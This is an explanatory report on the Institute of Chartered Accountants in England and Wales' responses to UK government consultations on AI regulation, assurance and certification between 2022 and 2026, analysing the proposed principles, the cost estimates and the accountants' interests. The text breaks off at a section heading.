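# ICAEW's responses to UK government consultations on AI regulation and assurance

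## What was the government proposing, and why did an accountancy body respond?

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) is a professional body that has held a royal charter since 1880. Between September 2022 and January 2025 it responded to three UK government consultations on artificial intelligence. Two were about how the UK should regulate AI. The third was about a questionnaire to help organisations, especially small ones, manage the AI they build or use. ICAEW calls its formal responses representations and numbers them by year, so REP 62/23 is number 62 of 2023. It has also commented on the government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system, or the way a company runs it, deserves trust.

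Few accountants build AI, but they audit the companies that do and advise many of the companies that buy it. They also already work under the sort of regime the government proposed for AI, in which several regulators with overlapping responsibilities apply broad principles.

### One institute, two roles

ICAEW had more than 166,000 members in some 146 countries in 2023, working in companies and public bodies as well as in accountancy firms. It represents them to governments and also regulates them. ICAEW's *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), numbered REP 62/23, describes the regulatory role. ICAEW authorises firms and individuals to carry out audit, investment business, insolvency and probate work, supervises their compliance with money laundering rules, investigates complaints and holds to account those who fall short. Its Professional Standards Department does this work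 separately from the rest of the institute, overseen by an independent ICAEW Regulatory Board. ICAEW's *Unlocking Business* (2025), a later response on red tape, lists four of the regulators that oversee ICAEW itself: the Financial Reporting Council, the Legal Services Board, the Insolvency Service and an office that oversees professional bodies' work against money laundering.

ICAEW's technology team prepared all three AI responses. The team is part of the institute's representative side and makes its policy on technology and the digital economy.

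The one exception to this separation is a few paragraphs of REP 62/23, in which ICAEW writes as a regulator that expected to apply the policy itself rather than as a members' body. The government had asked regulators in its 2023 consultation what support they would need, and ICAEW answered on behalf of its own regulatory staff. It said they would need technical skills, for instance in the security of AI models, and legal help in deciding who is to blame in complex cases. They would also need a way to find out where the firms they supervise use AI, which is hard when a software supplier has built it into a product.

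### From six principles to five

On 18 July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a policy paper proposing that existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field. The UK had no general law on AI, and the paper did not propose one. If a tool ranked job applicants, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office would look at how it used personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission at whether it discriminated. The government reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology whose dangers depend on how people use it, so rules should apply to particular uses. Regulators were to start with guidance and voluntary measures, and to concentrate on risks for which they had clear evidence.

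The government proposed six principles to keep the regulators broadly consistent. AI should be safe; be technically secure and work as designed; be suitably transparent and explainable; and take account of fairness. A legal person should be responsible for it, and people should have a way to challenge its results or get redress.

The government turned this outline into fuller proposals in a white paper, also called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", on 29 March 2023. A new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had by then taken over AI policy. It merged the two principles on safety and technical security, which left five:

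- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

In a news article about its response, ICAEW (2023) gave the white paper's aims as growth, public trust in AI and a stronger position for the UK as a global leader. (The article has the consultation opening in May. It opened with the white paper in March.)

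The five principles had no legal force of their own. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers. The government expected to later add a duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it set no date. Such a duty is fairly weak, because regulators must consider the principles when making decisions but may still decide that something else matters more.

The other main change from 2022 was that DSIT proposed a set of "central functions" for government: assessing AI risks across sectors, helping regulators apply the principles coherently, monitoring whether the whole arrangement worked, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, scanning for new developments, and keeping UK rules compatible with those abroad. ICAEW's *Establishing a Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulating AI* (2022), or REP 81/22, had asked for a central body to keep regulators consistent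 and to monitor the regime as a whole. The government moved in that direction six months later, though nothing on record shows that ICAEW's letter influenced it.

Both papers also had to define AI. The government defined it by two characteristics, adaptivity (the system learns from data) and autonomy (it can act without a human directing each step), and left regulators to write more detailed definitions for their own sectors. ICAEW thought autonomy was the wrong test. Its example was software that flags possible money laundering for a human to review. The software takes no action, but if it misses a suspicious transaction, the reviewer will probably miss it too, because people tend to trust an authoritative system. ICAEW added that the UK's rules on screening investments for national security already used a definition of AI that covered predictions and recommendations. It acknowledged that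 its objection matters less if a flag is itself a decision, because the money-laundering tool would then already be in scope. Regulators could have read the 2022 paper either way on this point, which is a fair criticism of its definition.

The European Union, by contrast, was preparing a single law on AI. The AI Act, still a draft when ICAEW wrote its first two responses, sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few and puts binding requirements on the high-risk ones. The applicant-ranking tool is high-risk under the Act, so its maker has to meet a list of legal obligations before selling it in the EU. The UK proposal instead set out five principles, which the relevant regulators would interpret and apply.

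### Why accountants had a stake

ICAEW had been interested in AI for years before the 2022 paper. It published a report on AI and the future of accountancy in 2017 and another on corporate finance advice in 2019, and in May 2020 it organised a parliamentary hearing on AI jointly with a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The institute listed this work in its *AI Strategy Survey* (2021), a letter to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and offered to help run a professional services strand of the coming national AI strategy.

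In that letter, ICAEW argued against new rules for its own field. It saw no demand or empirical evidence for specific regulation of AI in professional services, and pointed out that at least 18 regulatory and professional bodies already oversaw the advisory work of the biggest firms. Fifteen months later, it told DCMS that a good regulatory regime for AI was essential. The two positions are compatible, since the first was about accountants, lawyers and consultants and the second was about the whole economy. Both also suit a profession that is already heavily regulated and has unregulated competitors.

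ICAEW came close to making that point itself in 2023. Anyone in the UK may call themselves an accountant, because the law protects only the title "chartered accountant". ICAEW expected more start-ups to sell accounting advice produced by generative AI, leaving customers with no regulator to turn to when the advice was bad. That gap is a real problem for those customers, and it also matters to ICAEW's members because the start-ups would compete with them.

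AI regulation might also bring accountants work. ICAEW wrote that the profession's long record in audit, risk management and assurance left it well placed to help shape how the country identifies and manages AI risks. It offered to take part in the central risk function and in any body that designed a certification scheme. It has stayed active in the field, and the speakers at its *AI assurance conference* include its own Head of Tech Policy, Esther Mallowah. ICAEW's members sell the kind of independent checking it recommends for AI, but they also know more than most about how such checking goes wrong, so the recommendation deserves detailed consideration.

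### Assurance, certification and accreditation

Accountants use "assurance" in a narrower sense than the government does. Their model is the company audit, in which directors prepare accounts and claim that these give a true and fair view of the company's finances. An auditor, who must be independent of the directors, tests that claim against accounting standards and reports a conclusion to the shareholders, who rely on it. Non-financial claims can be assured in the same way, provided that someone makes the claim, an independent practitioner examines it against stated criteria, and someone else relies on the conclusion.

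The practitioner can give "reasonable" or "limited" assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to conclude that the claim is correct. For limited assurance, they do less work and say only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

DSIT's definition of AI assurance covers any work to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system, or the way an organisation manages it, is trustworthy. Under that definition, a developer that tests its own model and publishes the results is doing AI assurance, whereas an accountant would regard those results as only a claim that has yet to be assured.

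To see how the three terms apply, suppose the company behind the applicant-ranking tool tells employers that the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other.

In assurance, an independent practitioner checks, say, six months of the tool's results against the two-point margin and an agreed definition of "equally qualified", then writes a report for the employers. The report can be specific and include reservations. It might conclude that the claim holds for office jobs but that there were too few warehouse applicants to tell.

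A certification body compares the tool, or the company, with a published set of requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. Certificates appeal to employers because they are quick to read, but an employer has to know what a certificate covers. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company could be certified to that standard and still sell a tool that marks women down.

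In **accreditation**, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether the certification body is competent to do its job. UKAS does not examine the recruitment tool itself.

A company that only fills in a questionnaire about its own procedures has done none of these things, even if it answers honestly. This matters for ICAEW's third response.

A payroll or cloud company will often hire an auditor to examine its controls once and then show the report to all its customers, so that they don't each have to send an inspector. ICAEW suggested in 2022 that practitioners could adapt these "service auditor reports" for AI, and returned to the idea in its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025). One difficulty is that there is no equivalent of accounting standards for testing whether a shortlisting tool is fair. Several reasonable statistical definitions of fairness exist, and a tool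 often can't satisfy all of them at once. A practitioner can still give a rigorous answer, but only about the definition agreed with the client.

ICAEW hasn't always distinguished between the three terms. In 2023 it called for an "AI assurance scheme" and gave the example of kitemarks for products and organisations that meet set requirements, which is certification.

### The three submissions, and whether there was a fourth

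| Response | Department | Subject | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAEW, REP 81/22, 26 September 2022 | DCMS | July 2022 policy paper with six principles | Regulating AI by its use is sensible, but a central body should keep regulators consistent, and UK rules need to fit with those abroad |
| ICAEW, REP 62/23, 21 June 2023 | DSIT | March 2023 white paper with five principles | The flexible approach is welcome, but it lacks practical detail, an ethics principle and a certification scheme |
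| ICAEW, REP 9/25, 28 January 2025 | DSIT | Draft self-assessment questionnaire, AI Management Essentials (AIME) | The tool could help small businesses, but most would struggle to complete it |

The last of these answered DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a consultation that ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025.

Since then, DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence open from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, has proposed an economy-wide "sandbox" in which companies could deploy AI products under modified rules and close supervision. In July 2026 the government issued a further call on data regulation and AI. There is no sign that ICAEW answered either. The responses it listed from July to 23 December 2025 include none on the Growth Lab, so any response would have come in the last fortnight before the deadline. The titles it listed from early May to 10 November 2026,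 the latest date on its list, are mostly about tax, financial reporting and financial markets, and none is about AI regulation, AI assurance or data regulation.

Two ICAEW responses from late 2025 mention AI briefly. In its response on the investment-screening rules, *NSI Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations 2021* (2025), ICAEW suggested an exemption for off-the-shelf AI products that companies supply to other businesses. In its December response on red tape, REP 98/25, the only AI risk ICAEW mentioned was "AI-driven fraud", which it listed with cyber threats and geopolitical volatility among the dangers that call for a coordinated response from regulators.

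REP 98/25 is relevant to the government's design for AI because it describes working under principles, which ICAEW prefers to prescriptive rules. It reports that nearly 60% of those at ICAEW's own roundtable on financial regulation found it hard to understand what regulators expect, and that many firms respond by doing more than the rules require, at a cost. People with grievances may well be more likely to attend such a roundtable, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Still, these firms deal with long-established regulators that publish extensive guidance. In 2023 the government was proposing to give new AI principles to regulators that had yet to write any guidance on them, and many of those regulators barely knew the technology.

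## Did ICAEW support regulation through principles and existing regulators?

ICAEW supported regulation through principles and existing regulators, but with so many reservations that by 2023 it preferred a single AI regulator, if the cost was not too high. In 2022 it called it sensible to regulate AI by its use, and saw an advantage in letting businesses deal with regulators they already knew. In 2023 it still supported the government's aims, but asked for a sixth principle and a legal duty behind all of them. Much of its unease was about vagueness, as it complained of too much "wait and see" and said businesses could not tell what the principles would require of them.

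DSIT published the government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation: government response to consultation*, in 2024. It had received 409 written responses, or 359 without the duplicates, blanks and spam. The reply lists ICAEW among the respondents, along with Deloitte and a rival accountancy body, the ACCA. Officials responded to themes rather than individual organisations, so a decision that matches ICAEW's request is only weak evidence that ICAEW influenced it.

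### A sixth principle

In 2022 ICAEW thought the government's proposed principles covered most concerns but should mention privacy and human wellbeing. In 2023 it wanted an additional principle of "Responsibility and Ethics".

ICAEW compared the white paper's principles with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The white paper was supposed to reflect the OECD's principles. ICAEW found transparency, robustness, accountability and fairness in the UK's list, but too little on human rights, democratic values, inclusive growth and sustainable development. It also argued from the accountants' own code of ethics that fairness is only one ethical consideration, and named integrity, competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as others.

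These two lists have little in common. Human rights and democracy are things an AI system might damage, while integrity and competence are qualities of the people who build or run it. Regulators could interpret a principle covering both very differently, and ICAEW already worried about this with the existing principles. Its suggestion that each regulator publish guidance on unethical uses would have helped a little.

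Many other respondents also wanted the principles to mention human rights. DSIT declined because regulators must already follow laws that protect human rights, democracy and the environment. That reasoning is reasonable for human rights but weaker for competence, since no general UK law sets a standard of competence for people who build AI.

### Software that only advises

ICAEW had good reason to object to "autonomy" as a test of what counts as AI. Suppose a bank's money-laundering software screens 100,000 payments a day and flags 200 for an analyst to review. If the software flags an innocent payment, the analyst may notice the mistake. If it misses a criminal one, nobody will catch the error in review, because nobody opens the other 99,800 payments. Human review therefore gives less protection against missed criminal payments, which are the more serious error.

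ICAEW found another example in the white paper, where the government used farm robots to illustrate AI. These robots may drive themselves around a field, but they only collect data for the farmer. The government was apparently counting an advisory system as AI even though the definition seemed to exclude it.

DSIT kept the test in its 2024 glossary, which defines "autonomous" as able to operate, act or decide without a human's "express intent or oversight". It is therefore still doubtful whether the bank's software meets the test. This uncertainty mattered little while the principles had no legal force, because the financial regulator can examine a bank's money-laundering controls whatever software the bank uses. The definition would matter much more if Parliament attached legal duties to it.

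### Legal force

ICAEW strongly agreed that regulators should have a duty to have due regard to the principles. It accepted a voluntary start, so that everyone had time to prepare, but wanted the government to set a date for the duty. It argued that businesses and regulators that are short of resources do mandatory work first. ICAEW had said much the same about businesses in 2022. It had also objected to regulators concentrating on risks with clear evidence, since they might wait for harm to happen.

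The argument works for regulators, because one with a full statutory workload and no spare staff will put off optional work on AI. It works less well for businesses. The duty would not have applied to them, so an overstretched business would still have had nothing mandatory to put first. DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gives the example of an AI supplier that acts against the fairness principle but breaks no existing law. Even with the duty, a regulator could not go beyond its existing powers to stop the supplier.

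To change that, ICAEW asked for some rules for businesses, mainly a legal requirement to keep a register of AI models. The register would record each model's inputs and outputs, how it works, what data it learned from and how it has changed, and regulators could ask to see it. What a business had to tell the public would depend on the risk. A business that used AI only to manage the performance of its own computer systems might not have to declare anything, while one that let AI make decisions about people automatically would have to say so and explain how the model works and how its developer trained it. ICAEW warned that a duty to declare every use would produce boilerplate.

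Scaling disclosure to risk is sensible, but the registers need more thought. ICAEW wanted users of AI as well as developers to keep records for regulators, and a small firm that buys AI inside its payroll software can't describe the training data. Developers may object too. At a round-table described in ICAEW's *Why patchy regulation is a challenge for AI* (2025), the head of finance at the AI company digiLab said regulators' checks already exposed so much of the company's technology that it was hard to protect its intellectual property.

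DSIT did not agree to the date or the registers. Most respondents had supported the duty, though some feared disruption if the government rushed it. DSIT said it would not hurry to legislate and would review the question using the AI plans it had asked some regulators to publish by 30 April 2024. It also decided to make all government departments use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies explain the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. The standard resembles what ICAEW wanted from companies, but it applies only to government.

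### Gaps, conflicts and a shortage of experts

ICAEW cited London Capital & Finance as an example of a gap between regulators. The company sold "mini-bonds" to the public and then collapsed, costing some investors their life savings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulated some of the company's activities but not the mini-bonds. ICAEW feared that an AI product could fall outside every regulator's scope in the same way and cause physical harm as well as financial loss. It asked for a review of what each regulator covers.

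Start-ups that sell AI accounting advice are harder to regulate through existing regulators. The white paper's central risk function was meant to find gaps in regulation and assign each one to an existing regulator, but ICAEW pointed out that there is no regulator to assign this one to.

Regulators can also contradict each other. The energy regulator, Ofgem, required energy companies to contact customers and offer them smart meters, but data protection rules, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, stopped companies from marketing to customers who had opted out. Either regulator could fine a company for obeying the other. ICAEW concluded that coordination would reduce such contradictions but never remove them, because regulators have different priorities. Its members were still worried about this two years later, when Becky Shields, a partner at the accountancy firm Moore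 Kingston Smith, told ICAEW's round-table that regulatory conflict and duplicated effort were her firm's biggest concerns. The firm answers to the accountancy bodies, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the FCA.

DSIT responded to the coordination problem with guidance for regulators, a steering committee and a pilot advisory service called the AI and Digital Hub. Four regulators, including the FCA and the ICO, would jointly advise companies through the Hub. Ofgem was not one of them, so the Hub would not have covered ICAEW's example.

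ICAEW partly supported the government's idea of a shared team of AI experts to address the shortage of expertise among regulators, as did over three quarters of those who answered the question. DSIT chose instead to give regulators £10 million to build their own skills. In its impact assessment, DSIT had identified 61 regulators with potential AI risks in their field and estimated that a regulator's employee cost about £106,000 a year on average. Shared equally, £10 million would pay for roughly one and a half people at each regulator for one year. This was a small sum for the job, although it would go further because DSIT meant it to help the less experienced regulators in particular.

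ICAEW's most useful proposed remedy was probably a central register of AI risks, with common definitions and ratings and suggested ways to reduce each risk. Businesses could use other methods that worked as well. Two regulators looking at the same recruitment tool would then at least start from the same definition of "high risk". DSIT had already set up a team to assess AI risks, and promised to consult experts in 2024 on its method for an economy-wide risk register and whether it had missed any risks. The advice ICAEW wanted on reducing each risk would probably have been more useful to businesses.

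ICAEW also proposed a central complaints function. It somewhat agreed that existing routes to redress were adequate, but over half of respondents disagreed. ICAEW reasoned that AI mostly causes familiar kinds of harm, such as financial loss, but that one faulty tool can harm far more people than one bad adviser. The function would pass complaints to the right regulator, provide technical help and collect data on incidents. It would do little for the customer of an unregulated AI accountant, because there would be no regulator to pass the complaint to. An ombudsman with the power to decide cases might help, and people at DSIT's round-tables on public trust strongly supported one. DSIT promised neither a complaints function nor an ombudsman, and said regulators were already working on redress within their existing remits.

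Finally, ICAEW asked for regulators to be able to commission a "skilled persons review" when they suspect misconduct involving AI. Financial regulators can already order similar reviews, in which an independent expert examines a firm and reports back. The reviews would give regulators expertise they can't afford to employ permanently. Accountancy firms do many of these reviews in finance, so ICAEW's members would stand to gain. DSIT agreed only to look for gaps in regulators' powers.

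### A single regulator and its price

ICAEW thought a central AI regulator would solve several of these problems. It could gather scarce experts in one place, cover uses of AI that no one else regulates, and spare a consultancy that uses the same AI in several industries from contradictory demands. Existing regulators would work alongside it, and it would oversee their own use of AI. But ICAEW would drop the idea if the official estimates were right that it would cost £7,566.7 million, against £387 million for the government's plan.

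Both figures come from DSIT's impact assessment. They are totals over ten years for government and business together, in 2019 prices, with later years discounted at 3.5% a year.

| Cost over ten years (£ million) | Existing regulators, with a legal duty and central functions | Central regulator with EU-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running the regulators and central functions | 132 | 385 |
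| Businesses reading the rules | 5 | 34 |
| Businesses complying | 202 | 6,664 |
| Profits lost through bans and closures | 48 | 484 |
| **Total** | **387** | **7,567** |

ICAEW doubted the larger total because businesses that sell abroad have to meet stricter foreign rules anyway. This was a fair criticism of the method. DSIT said it was counting only costs beyond those businesses would face with the EU's AI Act in force, but in its worked example it assigned the full cost of compliance to every AI company in the UK, including exporters.

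Correcting this would not change the total much, though. In DSIT's example for 2023, companies that make AI pay £49 million of the compliance costs, and companies that use it, nearly all of them small, pay £513 million. ICAEW believed that most AI businesses sell abroad, while DSIT thought only a minority sell to the EU. But even removing every company that makes AI from the calculation would cut compliance costs by less than a tenth.

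ICAEW only touched on a better objection, which is that DSIT had priced a central regulator together with a copy of the draft EU AI Act. The cost of complying with those rules makes up 88% of the total, while the regulator itself, with 300 staff, accounts for £385 million. Replacing the spending on public bodies in the government's plan with the cost of that regulator gives a total of about £640 million. ICAEW's version would cost more, because it also wanted compulsory registers and disclosure, and existing regulators would keep some of the work. It would still probably cost far less than £7.6 billion, so the official estimates were a poor reason for ICAEW to give up its preference.

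The £387 million is uncertain too. DSIT had little evidence of what businesses would spend to follow non-binding principles, so it assumed a tenth of the EU-style cost, or £3,698 instead of £36,981 for each high-risk system. It also assumed that 10% of businesses using AI would act, rather than 40%. Together, these assumptions make compliance forty times as expensive for AI users under the central regulator.

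DSIT left the cost of conflicting rules out of its estimates because businesses already bear it. The estimates therefore did not count the removal of conflicts as a benefit of a single regulator, which was one of ICAEW's main reasons for wanting one. DSIT also did not put a money value on the harm each option would prevent, although it judged that the central regulator would benefit consumers most. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that did research for the estimates, cautioned in *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance annexes* that compliance costs alone do not show wider effects, such as changes in consumers' trust.

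In 2024 DSIT stuck with existing regulators, and said it would change the structure only if analysis showed this to be necessary.

### Limits on computing power

The white paper also discussed foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government asked whether "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model, could help govern them. For instance, a law might impose extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

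ICAEW doubted that a limit on models would work, because engineers were learning to train good models with less data and a developer could avoid the limit by linking several specialised models, each just below it. ICAEW suggested borrowing a rule from corporation tax. Small companies pay a lower rate, so an owner might split one business into several to qualify. To prevent this, the tax rules divide the profit limits by the number of companies under common control.

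If the limit for AI were 10^26 operations, a developer could link five models trained with 3 × 10^25 each, and all five would fall below it. Dividing the limit by five, as the tax rule would, lowers it to 2 × 10^25, so all five would exceed it. However, the rule would not cover a customer who links models from five unrelated developers, and it might cover a company with many small models that have nothing to do with each other. Five specialised models may also be much less capable than one model trained with the same total compute.

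ICAEW's point about efficiency is simpler and harder to answer. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, more of them will fall below a fixed compute limit, even if no developer tries to avoid it.

About half of those who answered the question also thought compute was an inadequate measure, and many of them expected compute limits to go out of date quickly, though nearly half saw some use for the measure. DSIT preferred to judge models by their capabilities, but it noted that some controls may have to apply before those are known, and suggested combining compute with capability tests. ICAEW left the question about other approaches blank.

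ICAEW left ten of the 33 questions blank. Four were about sandboxes, which is odd because ICAEW had praised the idea and had complained in 2022 that regulators ran them inconsistently. A more serious omission was the five questions about legal responsibility for AI or managing its risks, including who is liable when a foundation model causes harm. Elsewhere in the same response, ICAEW wrote that existing regulation did not settle legal responsibility and that its own regulatory staff would need legal help to decide who was to blame. Most respondents who did answer were not convinced that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly.

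### UK law in December 2026

ICAEW still has no timetable for the legal duty. The duty would need legislation, and the UK has no general AI act. In 2024 DSIT expected every country to need laws on AI eventually, but said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It also made a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules would apply to developers, so they would not require regulators to apply the five principles.

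Parliament has passed narrower measures. For example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to assess the economic effects of its policy options for AI and copyright, which it did in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For most other uses of AI, regulators still rely on their existing powers. It is unclear whether DSIT ever finished its risk register.

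## What certification scheme did ICAEW want, and who would run it?

Besides new legal duties, ICAEW wanted a voluntary certification scheme for AI, which would not need an act of Parliament. An independent body would design and run the scheme, and ICAEW hoped to be part of that body. The government has since decided to start with the qualifications of the people who check AI, and has left certification of AI products out of its plans.

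### From questionnaire to kitemark

ICAEW described the scheme in several separate answers to the 2023 consultation. Put together, they give five steps:

1. The government's central risk function commissions an independent body to design and deliver the scheme, and oversees it.
2. The body sets requirements that follow the white paper's principles and relevant technical standards. It also issues "certificates of practice" to the people who will carry out assessments.
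3. Each organisation works out its level of risk, for example with a questionnaire about the nature of the organisation, the AI it develops and what that AI is for.
4. For lower-risk uses, the organisation assesses itself. For the highest-risk uses, someone independent verifies that it meets the requirements.
5. Organisations and products that pass carry a kitemark, and a public education programme explains what the mark means, as with food labels.

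Suppose the company that makes the applicant-ranking tool has 20 staff, builds on a language model rented from a large developer, and wants to sell to a supermarket chain. Because the tool helps decide who gets a job, the questionnaire should rate it as high-risk. An independent assessor would then test it against the requirements. The assessor might test fairness by comparing how often the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, and contestability by checking that a rejected applicant can ask a human to review the decision. If the company also used AI to sort its own invoices, it could assess that use itself.

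If the supermarket will only buy certified tools, the company has to get certified, which requires information from the developer of the language model. ICAEW expected buyers to pass requirements down the supply chain in this way. It thought certification would also give small businesses more confidence, since they mostly buy their AI and can't easily see what controls the seller has.

The supermarket can probably get a company of 20 people to meet its demands, but that company has far less influence over a large AI developer and may have to rely on whatever the developer publishes. If few buyers insist on the kitemark, overstretched businesses may neglect a voluntary scheme, since ICAEW itself says they put mandatory work first.

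The questionnaire is another weak point. Independent verification costs money, so a company that rates its own risk has a reason to rate it low. ICAEW did not say who would check the answers. It also did not say whether self-assessed products would carry the same kitemark as verified ones. If they did, buyers couldn't tell the two apart. ICAEW was warier of self-assessment by January 2025, when it told DSIT that it preferred certification.

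A kitemark may also give people too much confidence in an AI system. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, argued at ICAEW's first AI assurance conference in May 2025 that nobody can evaluate an AI system without knowing exactly how its owner will use it. The ranking tool might work well for office jobs and badly for warehouse jobs, or its behaviour might change when the developer updates the language model, but the kitemark would stay the same.

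ICAEW suggested certifying training data too. The company could train its tool on publicly available, "bias free" records of fictitious people and their CVs. But ICAEW also wanted this data to be comparable to the data the tool would process in use, and invented CVs will contain more of the job market's inequalities the more closely they resemble real ones.

### Payment cards and cyber security

ICAEW gave two existing schemes as models. One is PCI DSS, a set of security rules for businesses that handle payment card details. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies founded the council that maintains it. Small shops usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire, while the largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, often by an outside assessor approved by the council. Shops agree to follow the rules in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments.

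The other model is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre is responsible for it, and the company IASME delivers it. An organisation answers a questionnaire about matters such as firewalls and software updates, and a certification body marks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers.

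Both schemes vary the amount of checking, as ICAEW wanted. Both also rely on a powerful customer or gatekeeper to press businesses to comply. A shop that ignores the card rules risks penalties from its bank, and the government requires suppliers to have Cyber Essentials certification for some contracts. In its 2023 response, ICAEW did not name anyone who would do this for AI or ask the government to require certificates when buying AI.

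Insurers are one possibility. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), Cari Miller, who heads AI governance research at the Center for Inclusive Change in the US, suggested that insurers could exclude some risks from a company's policy unless the company took certain precautions. The trade association techUK believes this has begun. Its notice for a September 2026 event, *One year on*, describes insurers considering assurance when deciding on cover, and buyers increasingly writing AI governance into contracts. Many of techUK's members would like that to be true, and the notice gives no figures.

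It would also be harder to decide what an AI certificate should require. A Cyber Essentials assessor can check whether a company installed a critical software update within 14 days, but there is no equally simple test of whether a recruitment tool is fair.

### The case for accountants

ICAEW wanted a "key role" in the central risk function and a place on the certification body, alongside the Turing Institute and the British Computer Society (BCS), the chartered institute for IT. It cited accountants' record in risk management, which had recently extended to sustainability, and its own experience as a professional body in ensuring that members were qualified when they started work and remained competent and ethical afterwards. Its members already assessed outcomes in other fields, and ICAEW thought these skills could be "readily extended to AI".

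The word "readily" was optimistic. Seven weeks earlier, ICAEW had published *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023), an account of its own round-table on the subject. Participants said that nobody was yet assuring AI systems from end to end. A partner in risk advice was nervous about the lack of clear standards, and a lawyer said that existing standards concentrated on outcomes and not on how specialists could achieve them. One software company was auditing 64 of its algorithms and thought that a larger number would become unmanageable. Another participant said that banks were using thousands of AI models. The participants did not agree on who should develop certification for AI specialists.

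At the 2025 conference, Miller called AI assurance a "team sport". She thought anyone assessing a model's performance needed to be a data scientist, and she suggested an organisational psychologist for work on governance. Gareth James, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, said assurers should have experience of helping to build AI systems as well as using them.

Accountants are strongest on the parts of the job that resemble their existing work, such as checking an organisation's controls, staying independent of the client and writing a conclusion that others can rely on. They would need specialists to test the model itself, but this is manageable because auditors already use actuaries to check pension liabilities. The need for specialists supports ICAEW's request to be one of several members of the certification body.

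The number of positions ICAEW wanted is harder to justify. It asked to be in both the certification body and the central risk function that was supposed to oversee that body. Its members could also expect to carry out some of the assessments, using certificates of practice from a body ICAEW had helped to design.

### Who should write the test?

ICAEW wanted an independent body, such as a government department with experience of governance and risk management, to lead in defining the requirements for trustworthy AI. It wanted big technology companies to be consulted for their technical knowledge but not to lead, because they would be writing the "marking scheme" for their own products.

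The same reasoning applies to accountants, though less directly. They would mostly be assessing products rather than submitting their own, so they would gain little from lenient standards. But sending more products to independent verification would create more work for assessors, and requirements that concentrate on documents and controls would favour accountancy firms over small companies that specialise in testing models. As in company audit, assessors may also go easy on clients who choose and pay them.

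The large firms have a further conflict because they sell AI advice as well as assurance. James told the conference that EY tests AI on its own systems before rolling it out to clients. EY could not credibly certify a tool it had installed itself. Accountants have independence rules to deal with such conflicts, which give them an advantage over assessors who answer to no professional body.

ICAEW also gets some of its expertise from people who sell AI assurance. Mark Cankett, who leads Deloitte's AI assurance work worldwide, chairs ICAEW's AI Assurance Working Group, and Deloitte was the partner for its July 2026 conference. This isn't improper, and a working group without practitioners would know much less. But ICAEW would probably have objected to a similar link between Google and a body that set requirements for Google's models.

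ICAEW did not propose to run the scheme alone. It wanted an independent body with other members and a government function above it. That is a reasonable safeguard, but its strength would depend on details ICAEW did not give, such as who would chair the body and whether any member would represent people subject to AI decisions, including job applicants. Adding BCS would not remove the conflict of interest, because its members include senior technology executives (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). If ICAEW applied its rule for technology companies to everyone with a commercial interest, the professions could advise the body but not make its decisions.

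A month later, another accountancy body, ACCA, responded to the same white paper with EY in *Building the foundations for trusted artificial intelligence* (2023). Like ICAEW, they saw a "key role" for accountants in building trust in AI, and they suggested involving them in the government's education and awareness work. In a foreword, Michael Mainelli, a fellow of ACCA, proposed a different approach to certification, in which the UK would use existing international standards and accredited certifiers, as it does for gas boilers and aircraft. He thought this would be quicker than creating a new body, if the standards were good enough. Mainelli was also a director of UKAS, which accredits certifiers, so his proposal, like ICAEW's, favoured an institution close to its author.

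### What accountants can already use

Accountants can already assure AI, without a certification scheme, under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The standard covers almost any subject, as long as the practitioner first checks that the criteria for judging it are clear and relevant. It allows both reasonable and limited assurance, and the practitioner can bring in outside experts, such as a data scientist to test the model.

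Under ISAE 3000, "our recruitment tool is fair" would be too vague a claim to assure, whereas a practitioner could assure the company's narrower claim of a two-point margin between equally qualified men and women. But the standard doesn't specify whether two points is an acceptable gap, whether to compare age groups as well, or how many applications to test. Those criteria have to come from elsewhere, and ICAEW had wanted its independent body to write them.

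Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's Head of Tech Policy, acknowledged this limit in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). She said accountants could apply ISAE 3000 to AI, but that there was "a debate to be had" about how far it was sufficient and what further guidance or standards they might need. This position is more convincing than the one ICAEW took in 2023. Cankett was more optimistic at the May conference, where he said accountants could build on a huge amount of existing work, though he added that finance had taken over 200 years to develop its approach.

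### The government chose to start with people

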